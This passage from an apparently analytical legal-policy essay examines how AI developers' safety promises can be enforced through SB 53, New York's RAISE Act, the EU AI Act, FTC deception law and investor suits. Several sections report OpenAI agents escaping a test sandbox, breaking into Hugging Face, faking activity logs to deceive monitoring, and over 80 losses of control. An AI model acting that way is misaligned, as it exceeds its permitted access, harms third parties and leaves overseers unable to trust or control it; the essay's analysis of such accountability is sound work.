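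An insurance mandate gives an insurer no reason to prevent harm beyond its coverage limit. If its share is capped at $20 billion, it loses the same amount whether an accident costs $30 billion or $3 trillion. Trout expects precautions against insurable catastrophes to reduce larger ones as well. That is plausible when both have the same cause, such as stolen model weights, but an insurer would have no financial reason to pay for a safeguard that helped only in the worst cases.

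## Writing company promises into regulation

A statute can make a safety promise binding even when no customer, insurer or investor wants to enforce it. A public official enforces it instead, and the company cannot escape enforcement by changing suppliers. But lawmakers know much less about frontier models than the companies do, so they have mostly relied on regulatory incorporation, which gives legal force to a promise or standard that companies wrote first.

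### Four forms of incorporation

| Form | Example | Who writes the standard | Who may change it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow one's own framework | California's SB 53 | The company | The company | The state attorney general |
| Official code that eases proof of compliance | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others | The European Commission's AI Office, through a new drafting process | The Commission |
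| Private standard named in law | The National Electrical Code | A standards body, the National Fire Protection Association | The standards body, though lawmakers choose which edition applies | Local inspectors |
| Condition of public purchasing | Cybersecurity terms in American defence contracts | A government agency, which may borrow from industry | The agency, usually for new contracts | The purchasing agency and the Justice Department |

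A law that names a private standard must specify either a fixed edition or whichever edition is current. If it names the 2026 edition, the standards body cannot change anyone's legal duties by publishing a new one, but the law may soon be out of date. If it names the current edition, the law keeps up with the technology, but a committee on which companies may hold many of the seats effectively writes it.

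Breaking a government purchasing condition can bring heavy penalties. Under the federal False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly lies to get paid owes three times the government's loss, and a whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf receives a share of the money recovered. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity terms, and the former employee who brought the case received $2.61 million. An agency could require an AI developer to certify each year that it follows a dated copy of its safety framework. But the agency can drop the condition, and Anthropic's dispute with the defence department shows that a government customer may want fewer restrictions than its supplier.

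### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. That figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a company cannot avoid these duties by moving its models into a small subsidiary.

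A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

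The statute requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects but sets no minimum standard for any of them. The subjects include capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally.

The company must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Suppose Example AI has promised an outside assessment before every release. It deletes the promise on 1 June, releases a model on 2 June and publishes the new framework on 30 June. The attorney general could argue that the published version bound the company until it posted a replacement, but the statute does not settle the point. Example AI could avoid the argument by posting the new version on 1 June. It needs nobody's consent,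 so D, the company's loss from lawful withdrawal, is still little more than a week of bad press.

The ban on false statements is stricter. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework, and no frontier developer may make one about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators took part, so a company that drops an assessment must disclose that or lie about it.

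Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers four kinds of event:

1. Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises.
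3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
4. A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without names.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not silence or punish an employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or that it has violated the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe this. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.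 Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These rules cover only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law, and neither set of protections is designed for people who go to the press.

A large developer that breaks its own framework, makes a forbidden statement, or fails to publish or report required information faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, tips and suspicion.

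### The Midas Project's allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came roughly six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman described as the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards for such a model against behavior like deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers both sides.

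OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk coincided with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from substitute tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

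OpenAI had disclosed its interpretation in the safety report released with the model. It also wrote the framework, chose the substitute tests and judged the results. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and SB 53 does not require it to read ambiguous wording against the company that drafted it. Courts often apply such a rule to insurance policies, and a legislature could add one to SB 53. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and by early December no case under SB 53 had become public.

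### The Hugging Face attack

The reporting rule faced a harder test in July, when about 700 agents took part in OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

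KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the reporting rule covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first point seems right, but the exclusion covers only deception in a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Later in August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. The official had spoken before that report came out, though the state could still conclude that the faked logs did not show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

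On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack and related incidents. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which is close to the conduct that SB 53 penalises. But the two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

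The available remedies may explain the attorney general's choice of claims. Under SB 53, he can seek only a civil penalty when a company violates its framework, while the older laws let him ask a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models and to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 also covers only the published framework, and a company may keep its rules for securing a test environment in internal documents.

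### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, adopted in early 2026, replaced much of the text with language modelled on SB 53.

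New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases and instead requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, as California does. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the attorney general brings the cases. New York is stricter than California in two respects. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them and can write rules. This specialised office could demand clearer frameworks over time, which would be hard for an attorney general who learns of problems from news reports.

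### California's audit law

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which could provide the verifier that SB 53 lacks. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. California's Government Operations Agency will oversee "independent verification organizations", which must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify safety standards. A July analysis by the California State Assembly defined the bill's audits as checks of a system against state law or an "advanced safety standard". A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

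SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an auditor. SB 1047, the stricter safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits. But SB 813 becomes more useful in combination with SB 53, because if a company's framework promises an annual audit by one of these organisations, SB 53 requires the company to have it done, at least until the company removes the promise. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, expects audit requirements to follow and told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

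### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act creates duties that do not depend on what a company has promised. The provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains in detail how a company can fulfil these duties.

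Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A signatory can point to the code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission focuses on checking whether it follows the code. The Commission may also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, but signing does not give immunity. A company that doesn't sign has the same statutory duties and has to show that it fulfils them by other adequate means. The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with the code's and explain the gaps, and has warned that they may receive more requests for information.

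Signatories to the safety chapter still write their own frameworks, but the code limits what they can leave out. They must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must define measurable levels of risk, normally involve outside evaluators, and send the AI Office each updated framework within days. A company that withdrew from the code would lose a convenient way to prove compliance but would still have its duties under the Act, so it would gain much less than a company does by deleting a promise in California.

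Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had begun to use these powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the AI Office had asked both companies for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that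 month, though it might wait until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies, and Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported the same position on 6 December.

### Does the AI Act cover internal testing?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't apply. It excludes research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act can apply to such a case.

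According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On this view, the escape itself brings the model under the Act. That is a sensible policy, but the testing exclusion depends on whether the provider has put the model on the market, and it is not obvious that a provider whose model escapes has done so.

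Other arguments for the Commission rely more closely on the Act's wording. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act requires providers to assess systemic risks that may arise from a model's development as well as its use, which would mean little if the exclusion covered all development. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although OpenAI would reply that it never intended to test in the real world. Finally, one of the attacking models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which fifteen state attorneys general distinguish from the unreleased model in a letter to Altman published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). If OpenAI had already put Sol on the European market, it would struggle to argue that the test came before release.

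If the companies win, the code will be weakest in the period when they have the most capable models and outsiders know least about those models. SB 53 is stronger on paper because it requires a framework to address the risks of internal use and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments.

### Maximum fines and the cost of delay

Suppose Example AI has an annual turnover of $20 billion. As before, keeping its promise to wait for an outside assessment costs $400 million, a breach would do $50 million of damage to its reputation, and there is a 60 percent chance that somebody proves the breach. The table assumes that the promise is part of the company's legal duties in each place, and that a proved breach leads to the maximum fine.

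| Law | Maximum fine | Expected cost of breaking the promise | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $50.6 million | Release |
| New York's RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | $51.8 million | Release |
| EU AI Act, 3 percent of turnover | $600 million | $410 million | Wait |

California's fine under SB 53 adds almost nothing to a company's financial incentive to delay a forbidden release. OpenAI's review of its agents' past behaviour costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). The largest fine for one violation would cover less than two days of that review. The attorney general would have to win the maximum fine for about 584 violations to make waiting cheaper than releasing. SB 53 does not specify whether a forbidden release counts as one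 violation in total, one per day or one per customer.

The EU's maximum fine is just large enough to deter Example AI. If the Commission imposed only half the maximum, the expected cost of a breach would fall to $230 million, and Example AI would release the model. The maximum is three percent of annual turnover, or about eleven days' sales, so it may not deter a company that expects months of delay. The power to restrict a model may be a stronger deterrent. If Example AI earns a quarter of its turnover in the EU, losing that market for a month would cost it about $417 million in sales.

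These figures also flatter California, because Example AI could avoid the fine there altogether by rewriting its framework before the release.

### Rewarding vague promises

A law that holds companies to whatever they write gives them a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a company that promises not to release a model until an outside assessor has had it for 30 days is exposed to fines, subpoenas and embarrassing evidence in court. A company that promises to "consider external input as appropriate" faces less risk, because it would be very hard to prove that it had broken its promise. A larger fine would strengthen the incentive to be vague unless the law also set minimum terms.

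Companies' safety frameworks were already loosely worded before SB 53. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) cites Meta's framework, which rated a model "high" risk if it provided "significant uplift" towards a catastrophe and "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" one. Experts could reasonably disagree about what either phrase means. Ayobami proposes that regulators define each risk level with examples of what a model can do, such as enabling a research team to progress more than twice as fast as teams without it.

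Nobody has yet shown that SB 53 made frameworks vaguer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found in a 2026 index cited by KQED that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. Competition and the difficulty of measuring the risks could explain this even if the law had no effect.

SB 53's defenders see it as a first step. The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. The law now requires them all to publish one and makes lying about it illegal. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong and that he had worked to write a bill the governor would sign. After the veto of SB 1047, the realistic alternative may have been no law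 at all. Disclosure also helps outsiders even when no penalty is imposed, since the Midas Project could make its case by comparing OpenAI's framework with its safety report.

Standards that companies write for themselves can later become common ones. Ayobami gives the example of American banks, which before the 2008 financial crisis designed their own stress tests to estimate how they would fare in a recession. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve provided standard scenarios, though banks could still use their own models to project the results. That change followed a crisis, however, and AI policy is meant to prevent one.

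SB 53's provisions for updating the law are modest. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) said the state's Department of Technology would recommend updates every year, but the statute limits these recommendations to the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers. They don't cover what a framework must contain or when a company may change it, so improving those rules depends on new legislation. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has called for SB 53 to be strengthened, according to Mission Local.

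The legislature could let companies write their own frameworks and still close the easiest loopholes. It could require a measurable trigger and a stated action for each catastrophic risk, require ambiguous terms to be interpreted against the company, and let a weaker framework apply only to models whose training begins after the company publishes it. A company that discovered a harmful mistake in its framework could ask the state for an exemption. Developers would lose some flexibility, and the state would need officials who understand the models. That need is the main practical argument for an office like New York's.

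### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state law (pre-emption), and SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that does so. A pre-emption statute could remove both a company's duty to follow its framework and the state official's power to enforce that duty. The framework would stay on the company's website unchanged, but it would be a voluntary pledge.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state AI laws, partly by creating a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress can, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to add one to that year's defence bill also failed. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) counts three such federal attempts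 that Bonta has opposed. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that when Bonta sued OpenAI in November, federal legislators were still debating AI regulation, including a proposal for compulsory independent security audits.

There is a good case for a single national rule, since a frontier model is the same in every state and a federal agency could employ more experts than most states. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he prefers federal regulation for that kind of risk. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that Bonta has warned against giving Congress exclusive authority because it has so often failed to act on data protection and AI. The worst outcome for anyone relying on company promises would be a federal copy of SB 53 that also barred states from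 improving on it, because no state could then add the verification that SB 53 lacks. Congress could instead set a minimum and let states exceed it, or let state attorneys general enforce the federal rule, as they already can with the federal law on children's online privacy.

State enforcement has other weak points. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a federal customer might be able to negotiate an exception that California would have refused. Musk's AI company is also suing over a different California law, on the disclosure of training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the company wants the appeal court to apply the First Amendment's strictest free speech test. If it succeeds, other laws that compel AI companies to publish information will be harder to defend.

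A promise that a company also makes in a contract may survive pre-emption. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), members of a frequent-flyer programme sued the airline for reducing the value of miles they had already earned. Federal law barred states from regulating airlines' prices and services, and the Supreme Court held that this blocked the members' claims under Illinois consumer-protection law. The Court allowed their claims for breach of contract, however, because these would hold the airline to terms it had set itself. The decision interpreted a statute about airlines, and Congress could word an AI law differently. A company that wants its safety promise to outlast SB 53 could still improve the odds by also making it in a deed to an independent trustee.

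## Treating a broken promise as deception

The claims that failed in *Wolens* were consumer-protection claims. No federal statute yet blocks such claims against AI companies, and they can cover promises made outside any contract, such as those on a sales page or in a published safety framework.

Publishing a pledge doesn't by itself oblige a company to keep it. But customers may buy its products, and investors its shares, because they believe what it said about its own conduct. If what it said was false, the company has made money by misleading them. The legal wrong is the false statement, not the dangerous release, so a company that plainly tells customers it has stopped testing its models can release an untested one without deceiving them.

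Promises about the future are harder to challenge than statements about the present. A company lied if it never meant to keep its promise, but it may not have lied if it sincerely changed its mind later. If it then leaves the promise on its website, however, it misleads every new customer.

### One promise under Section 5

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under a 1983 policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably and if it is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they buy or do. The FTC lists "failure to perform promised services" among its examples of deception. It doesn't have to prove that a company intended to deceive.

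Suppose Example AI's sales page says, "An outside evaluator tests every model before we release it." The company then releases a model that no outsider has tested.

The first element is easy to prove from the sales page, the release date and the absence of any test. The second is also easy to prove, because a reasonable customer would take "every model" literally. Example AI could not rely on an exception buried in its terms of service. In a case against the fuel-card company Corpay, an appeals court held that fine print did not correct misleading advertisements. The print was so small that the company's own employees used enlarged copies to read it, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

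Example AI would probably contest materiality. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve safety are material. But the company could reply that people choose a chatbot for its price and abilities, and that testing whether it helps with biological weapons mainly protects people other than its customers. The FTC would have a stronger case if a hospital had asked about outside testing before signing up.

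### What happened to privacy promises

The FTC has enforced voluntary promises in this way since the early days of the web, when the law required few American companies to publish a privacy policy.

GeoCities hosted personal home pages for more than 1.8 million members, about 200,000 of them aged 3 to 15, according to the FTC (1998). The company had said it would not release details such as members' income or marital status without permission, CBS News reported. The FTC charged it with misrepresenting why it collected personal information, in the agency's first internet privacy case. GeoCities settled in August 1998 without paying a fine. The order, which became final the following February, required it to post a clear privacy notice, get parents' consent before collecting data from young children, and let existing members have their data deleted.

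Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, promised not to rent out customers' information without consent. In 2003 it began renting the information to marketers, then rewrote its policy to allow this and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. The FTC called the rental deceptive and the retroactive change unfair. Under the 2004 settlement, Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned and agreed not to apply such changes to data it had already collected without customers' consent.

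The Gateway case supports an amendment rule that protects people who have already relied on a promise. Applying it to AI safety takes some care because Gateway's customers had handed over data they could not take back, whereas a chatbot subscriber can cancel next month.

Facebook's case shows how much more a second breach can cost. In November 2011 it agreed to settle charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly made it public. The order, final in August 2012, required outside privacy assessments every two years for 20 years but imposed no fine. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, for violating that order. It also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, and Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally. Almost eight years passed between the settlements, long enough for a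 company to release many generations of AI models.

### Why the first breach is cheap

Section 5 carries no civil penalty for a first violation. The FTC usually obtains an order requiring the company to stop, and the company faces penalties only if it breaches that order. In 2025 these were up to $53,088 per violation. If a court counted one violation a day, a six-month breach would cost the company less than $10 million. A penalty as large as Facebook's is possible only because the FTC can argue that each affected user is a separate violation.

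For decades the FTC could also ask federal courts to make a first offender repay its customers. The Supreme Court ended this in April 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about a payday lender that lower courts had ordered to pay about $1.3 billion. The justices held unanimously that Section 13(b), the provision the FTC had used, allows injunctions but not monetary relief.

The FTC can still recover money by a slower route. It must first win an order in its own administrative proceedings, then go to court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Companies sometimes settle before the end, but even that can take years. The FTC first sued Corpay and its chief executive in 2019, and they only recently agreed to pay $100 million, subject to final approval. Refunds would also be hard to calculate for a safety promise, because a subscriber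 whose chatbot worked well has lost little if the company skipped a test it had promised.

Many state laws allow penalties for a first breach. California can seek $2,500 per violation, and Florida up to $10,000 if the violation is wilful. In the running example, Example AI would rather wait than release only if the penalty reached about $583 million. At California's rate that is roughly 233,000 violations, which is plausible if a court counts each misled subscriber. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual misleading communications about its pelvic mesh products. But a court could also count far fewer violations or set a smaller penalty for each, so a company can't know in advance how large the penalty for a lie will be.

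### Claims by investors

Investors can sue under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud. They have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false and material statement, that they relied on it, and that they lost money when the truth emerged. For widely traded shares, courts can presume reliance because the market price reflects public information.

The main obstacle is that courts often treat statements about ethics and compliance as aspirations. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the health insurer Cigna had said it had policies and procedures to comply with the law and that integrity was important to it. Its share price fell after regulators found serious failures in its Medicare business and stopped it from enrolling new customers. Investors sued, but a federal appeals court rejected their claim because the statements were too general for a reasonable investor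 to rely on.

Another appeals court ruled similarly in a 2017 case about Hewlett-Packard's ethics code. The company's chief executive, Mark Hurd, had promoted the code and later resigned after an investigation into his relationship with a contractor and inaccurate expense reports. The court held that a code describes how a company wants its staff to behave and does not guarantee that they will. Otherwise, any breach of a code could become securities fraud. A developer could make the same argument about much of its safety framework.

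A specific description of current practice can support a deception claim even when general assurances cannot. After Russian hackers compromised the software company SolarWinds, the Securities and Exchange Commission sued it over its public statements. In 2024 a judge dismissed the claims about general assurances in press releases and blog posts, but allowed the claim about a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described particular password and access controls. The agency dropped the case in November 2025, before trial.

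Two other limits matter for AI companies. A statutory safe harbour protects many forward-looking statements by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings. It excludes initial public offerings, which is relevant to Anthropic's share offering. Investors must also show that they lost money. If a company breaks its safety promise and beats its rivals to market, and its shares rise, its shareholders have no claim, however much risk the company imposed on everyone else.

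### Which sentences create liability

The sentences below are invented. Those in the second column would be much easier to enforce if they proved false.

| Probably not actionable | Probably actionable if false | Evidence of falsity |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do." | "An outside evaluator tested this model for 30 days before release." | The evaluator's access dates |
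| "We believe developers should use independent auditors." | "An independent auditor has reviewed our controls every year since 2024." | A year without a review |
| "We invest heavily in safety research." | "Last year we used 20 percent of our computing power for safety research." | Computing records |
| "We take a rigorous approach to security." | "Nobody can copy our model weights without two colleagues' approval." | One employee who can |

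A pledge that includes a number can still be ambiguous. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI far more capable than people, and pledged to give it, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the team received only 1 to 2 percent, much of it on the oldest and worst chips. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, but it could argue that the four years have not ended, or that other safety work counts towards the total. An annual minimum and a definition of which work counted would have made the pledge easier to enforce.

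Florida mentions the pledge as background, but its specific deception allegations concern OpenAI's assurances that ChatGPT was safe and adequately tested. That choice makes sense because consumers are more likely to have relied on a claim about the product than on one about the research budget when they subscribed. Scientists who joined OpenAI because of the pledge may have relied on it far more, but consumer law was not written to protect employees.

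### The FTC in 2026

The FTC has shown little interest in frontier safety promises and is not known to have sued a leading developer for breaking one. At a Senate hearing in April 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*). His statement does not rule out a case about an ordinary false statement, which would require no new AI regulation.

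In its most ambitious recent proposal, a policy statement of 1 July, the FTC argued that consumers expect AI systems to give the most accurate answers they can. A company that deliberately steers answers towards another goal without clearly disclosing it may therefore be deceiving consumers, even if it does so to comply with state law. The FTC's example is a model trained to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Unintentional errors by a model would not count as deception, according to an analysis on Mondaq.

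Under the proposal, the FTC infers a promise of accuracy largely from how companies market their products. This goes further than enforcing an explicit safety promise, so if the FTC can do that, it can also hold a company to a safety promise it made in writing. But the same theory might discourage some safety measures. A developer that trains its model to give deliberately incomplete answers about pathogens is also steering it away from what the user asked for, and would be wise to disclose this prominently.

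The agency's independence from the White House is also in doubt. By the time of the hearing, President Trump had fired its two Democratic commissioners, and only two Republicans remained on the five-member commission. Ferguson said the White House had not asked him to take up or drop cases, but acknowledged discussing policy questions with its advisers. Both commissioners said they would accept dismissal by a future Democratic president. Such an agency may hesitate to sue over an agreement the president sponsored. It could also sue a company the president dislikes, and even a well-founded case would then look like retaliation.

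### The lawsuits against OpenAI

States and private groups have been more active. On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

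LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It argues that OpenAI acted unlawfully by breaking the state's computer-crime statute, and it cites a law in force since January that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. It also argues that OpenAI acted unfairly by leaving others to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST wants an injunction against unauthorised access to computers and against unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and no ruling had become public by early December.

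None of this depends on a broken promise. A private claimant who alleges fraud under this law generally has to show that it relied on the false statement, which LASST would have trouble doing. LASST still has to show that it lost money or property. According to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, it claims to have lost the resources it diverted to educating regulators and the public about the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory from a doctors' association in 2023, as long as the spending was not simply preparation for the lawsuit.

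The California attorney general does not need to prove reliance or a loss of his own, and the suit he filed on 16 November alleges deception. His office says OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The meaning of "strict" is debatable, but monitoring records could show whether oversight was constant. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, and that the state says the company told it of more than 80 losses of control during testing. A ruling that the assurances were misleading would show that deception law can cover a developer's statements about internal testing as well as claims about its products.

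Other claimants want courts to restrict development itself. Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In November several nonprofits sued five developers to block further work on the most advanced models, as Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports. They rely on the technology's dangers, including warnings by the companies' own leaders, so a company could face such a claim even if it had kept every promise.

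### Did signing the accord make it enforceable?

Because six executives signed the accord in public, a company that ignored it may seem to be deceiving consumers. The signatures help to prove who made the statement. But the FTC's power over deception covers commercial speech, so a signatory could object that it was taking part in a political event and not selling anything. *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) weakens that defence. The California Supreme Court held that Nike's public replies to criticism of its factories could be commercial speech, because the company was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included customers.

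The accord's loose wording is a bigger problem. The signatories' statement that they are "committed" to the controls would be misleading if internal documents showed that one of them never intended to act. But the accord sets no deadline, so a company that was merely slow could deny breaking its promise. Materiality would also be hard to prove, because news reports called the accord nonbinding and a reasonable customer had little reason to treat it as a guarantee.

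Signing the accord therefore did not make it enforceable as a whole. A signatory takes on much more risk if it later tells customers it has put all four layers in place, because that is a claim about its current practice. The practical step for a customer or regulator is to ask each company for that statement in writing, with the auditor's name and the audit date.

### Promising less, and having to disclose

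Deception law gives companies the same incentive to be vague as SB 53 does. Suppose a precise promise of outside testing would bring Example AI $40 million of extra profit, while a slogan about caring for safety would bring $25 million. If there is a 5 percent chance that the company will break the promise and pay $583 million, the expected liability is about $29 million. The promise is then worth about $11 million, so the company's lawyers will recommend the slogan, even if its engineers intend to go through with the tests.

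A company is safer still if it says nothing. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. A company can be liable for a half-truth, such as announcing a favourable test result while hiding a failed one, but it can avoid that liability by announcing neither result.

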